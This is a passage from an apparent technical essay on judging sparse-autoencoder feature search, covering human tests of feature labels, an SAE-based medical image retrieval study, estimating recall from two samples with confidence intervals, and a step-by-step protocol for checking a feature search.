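| Does the label predict when the feature is active? | The label and some texts | The label describes the feature |
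| Is the returned text relevant? | The searcher's need and the text | The search found what the searcher asked for |
| Does the result help the user? | A real task | The search was worth using |

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people answer the question about labels. They had trained a language model to write labels directly from a feature's decoder column. The training favoured labels that another model could use to write texts that strongly activated the feature.

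In the human test, three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they saw a label and two texts with similar meanings, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all. They had to pick the activating text. The annotators didn't know which method had produced the label, and the texts appeared in random order.

On average, the annotators were right for 43.67 of the 50 features with labels from SAEExplainer, 40.67 with labels from Claude, 37.33 with labels from GPT, and 31.00 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would give 25. If the annotators knew the answer whenever a label was informative and guessed otherwise, the default labels were informative for 24% of features and SAEExplainer's for about 75%. Chance could explain SAEExplainer's lead over Claude, but not its lead over the default labels.

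This is a well-designed test of labels. It uses people where most such tests use a language model, and the similar second text can expose a label that is too broad. But the annotators weren't told what a searcher was looking for, so they couldn't judge relevance. One feature in the paper responds to film titles containing the word "Hates", and SAEExplainer describes it that way. That label would do well in the human test, but someone using the feature to look for films about hatred would get comedies with provocative titles.

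A feature can also fail the label test and still find relevant texts, as some oddly labelled features in SPLARE did. Relevant texts don't always help, though. Someone collecting jailbreaks to test a chatbot might receive 50 copies of the same one, which are all relevant but no more useful than a single copy.

The people who made a search are the best judges of whether its results help. Thomas and colleagues give the example of someone who types a company's name to reach its website. Assessors who don't recognise this purpose will give no credit for returning the site, and hiring more of the same assessors won't correct the error. Bing avoids this error by using labels from real searchers.

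*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) scores its image searches without human judgements of relevance. The researchers trained SAEs on the embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images from two vision models, BiomedParse and DINOv3. To find similar images, they compared each image's five strongest features. They scored a search by the average cosine similarity between the vision model's full embedding of the original image and those of the top five results.

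By this measure, five features kept 97.7% of the quality of a search with BiomedParse's full embeddings (0.954 against 0.976) and 92.8% with DINOv3's (0.831 against 0.895). But the full embeddings are used both to run the competing search and to score the results, so a feature search can never beat them. If the embeddings wrongly place two scans close together because they are similarly bright, a feature search that corrects the mistake gets a lower score.

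The percentages also have no clear zero point, because cosine similarities between unrelated medical images can be high. Even a single feature gave BiomedParse a score of 0.93. If random pairs of images averaged 0.90 (an invented figure), five features would have achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over a random choice, rather than 97.7%.

Wesp and colleagues also had a language model choose features for one written query for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient. BiomedParse's features returned chest images, while DINOv3's returned images of the abdomen, even though DINOv3's similarity score had been lower. This was only one query, and the search started from words instead of an image, but the result suggests that similarity scores may not be a reliable measure of relevance. Wesp and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect and call expert evaluation a key next step.

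In 2019, Cai and colleagues had pathologists, the intended users, try a tool that searches for similar images of tissue. Pathologists can say whether two images look alike for a medically important reason, and whether seeing the second one helps with a diagnosis. Neither can be determined from similarity in the model's embedding space.

### Estimating recall from two samples

Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 texts in a corpus of a million, and a developer wants to know what share of all the relevant texts are among those 2,000. To estimate this, people judge the relevance of a random sample of the 2,000 and a random sample of the rest.

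| | Texts | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 2,000 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 1,600 |
| Feature does not fire | 998,000 | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,996 |

The estimated recall is

1,600 / (1,600 + 1,996) ≈ 0.44

A feature with 80% precision may have missed more than half of the relevant texts, even though the judges found only two misses in 1,000.

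This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on those two texts. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 1,000 is about 0.024% to 0.72%, or between about 240 and 7,200 misses in 998,000 texts. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 1,600/8,800 ≈ 0.18 to 1,600/1,840 ≈ 0.87, before allowing for uncertainty about precision.

Judges' mistakes can also change the result completely. If a judge wrongly accepts one irrelevant text in 500, about two texts in a sample of 1,000 will be wrongly counted as misses, which could account for the whole estimate of 1,996 missed texts. At least one more person should check every apparent miss, since each one stands for almost 1,000 texts. Judges can also overlook relevant texts because they get used to rejecting texts.

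A larger sample narrows the interval only slowly. If judges read 10,000 texts on which the feature didn't fire and found 20 relevant, the interval for recall would still run from about 0.34 to 0.57.

Sampling separately from texts where misses are likely is more efficient. Suppose a keyword search and a dense-embedding search return another 8,000 texts on which the feature didn't fire. Judges sample 500 of these and find 100 relevant, which suggests about 1,600 misses. They also sample 1,000 of the remaining 990,000 texts and find none relevant. If the feature found 1,600 relevant texts, its estimated recall is 1,600/3,200 = 0.50.

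Even if none of the 1,000 texts checked are relevant, there could still be up to about 3,600 relevant texts among the 990,000. Recall could then be as low as 1,600/6,800 ≈ 0.24. It is unlikely to be far above 0.50, because the other searches have already found so many texts that the feature missed. The developer has learned from 500 extra judgements that the feature is not good enough to remove dangerous texts by itself.

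The additional searches must use a different method from the first, such as keywords or embeddings. Texts on which the feature was weakly active are also worth sampling, but they won't reveal a subtopic on which the feature is inactive. Keyword and embedding searches also miss some relevant texts, so the random sample from the rest of the corpus is still necessary.

### A protocol for checking a feature search

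These methods can be combined into a check that works for a single important search:

1. Write down the need before running the search, including borderline cases. For "repetitive responses", decide whether a song with a chorus counts. Ideally, the person who will use the results does this.
2. Choose the features, weights and threshold on separate data, then keep them fixed.
3. Run a keyword search and a search with dense embeddings as baselines. Give them the same effort, such as example phrases for the embeddings.
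4. Pool the top results of all the methods, and add random samples from both sides of the feature's threshold. Keep a record of how each text entered the pool, because random samples and top results need different calculations.
5. Remove duplicates, shuffle the texts, and hide the method, the feature's label and its strength from the judges. A judge who sees "hedging" next to a text will be more inclined to find some.
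6. Have two people judge each text independently, report κ, and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third judge.
7. Report precision and recall with intervals, and compare the methods query by query.

Judging the top results of every method avoids the bias against new finds. Comparing methods directly also takes less work than estimating recall, because texts that two methods rank equally high don't affect which one scores higher. If the feature search and the embedding search share 70 of their first 100 results, the difference in precision depends only on the 30 results unique to each.

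A language model can help judge texts if people first test it on the same property. They should report separately how many relevant texts it rejects and how many irrelevant ones it accepts, because κ combines both errors. *NormasTCU* (2026), which compares model and human labels on a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, also checks how often a model's score falls within the range of scores that people gave the same document. This is fairer than counting every disagreement with one person as a model error.

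For the recall example, people would have to judge 1,700 texts: 200 on which the feature fired, 500 from the other searches and 1,000 from the rest. If two people judged each text, they would make 3,400 judgements. TREC-8's assessors judged about 120 documents an hour, so this would take about 28 hours and cost roughly $600 at TREC-8's rates. A developer who relies on a filter can afford that, but checking 30 to 50 queries on each of six datasets this way would take at least 5,000 hours. For a benchmark of that size, people could instead check a few hundred of the language model's decisions on each dataset, including some of its rejections.
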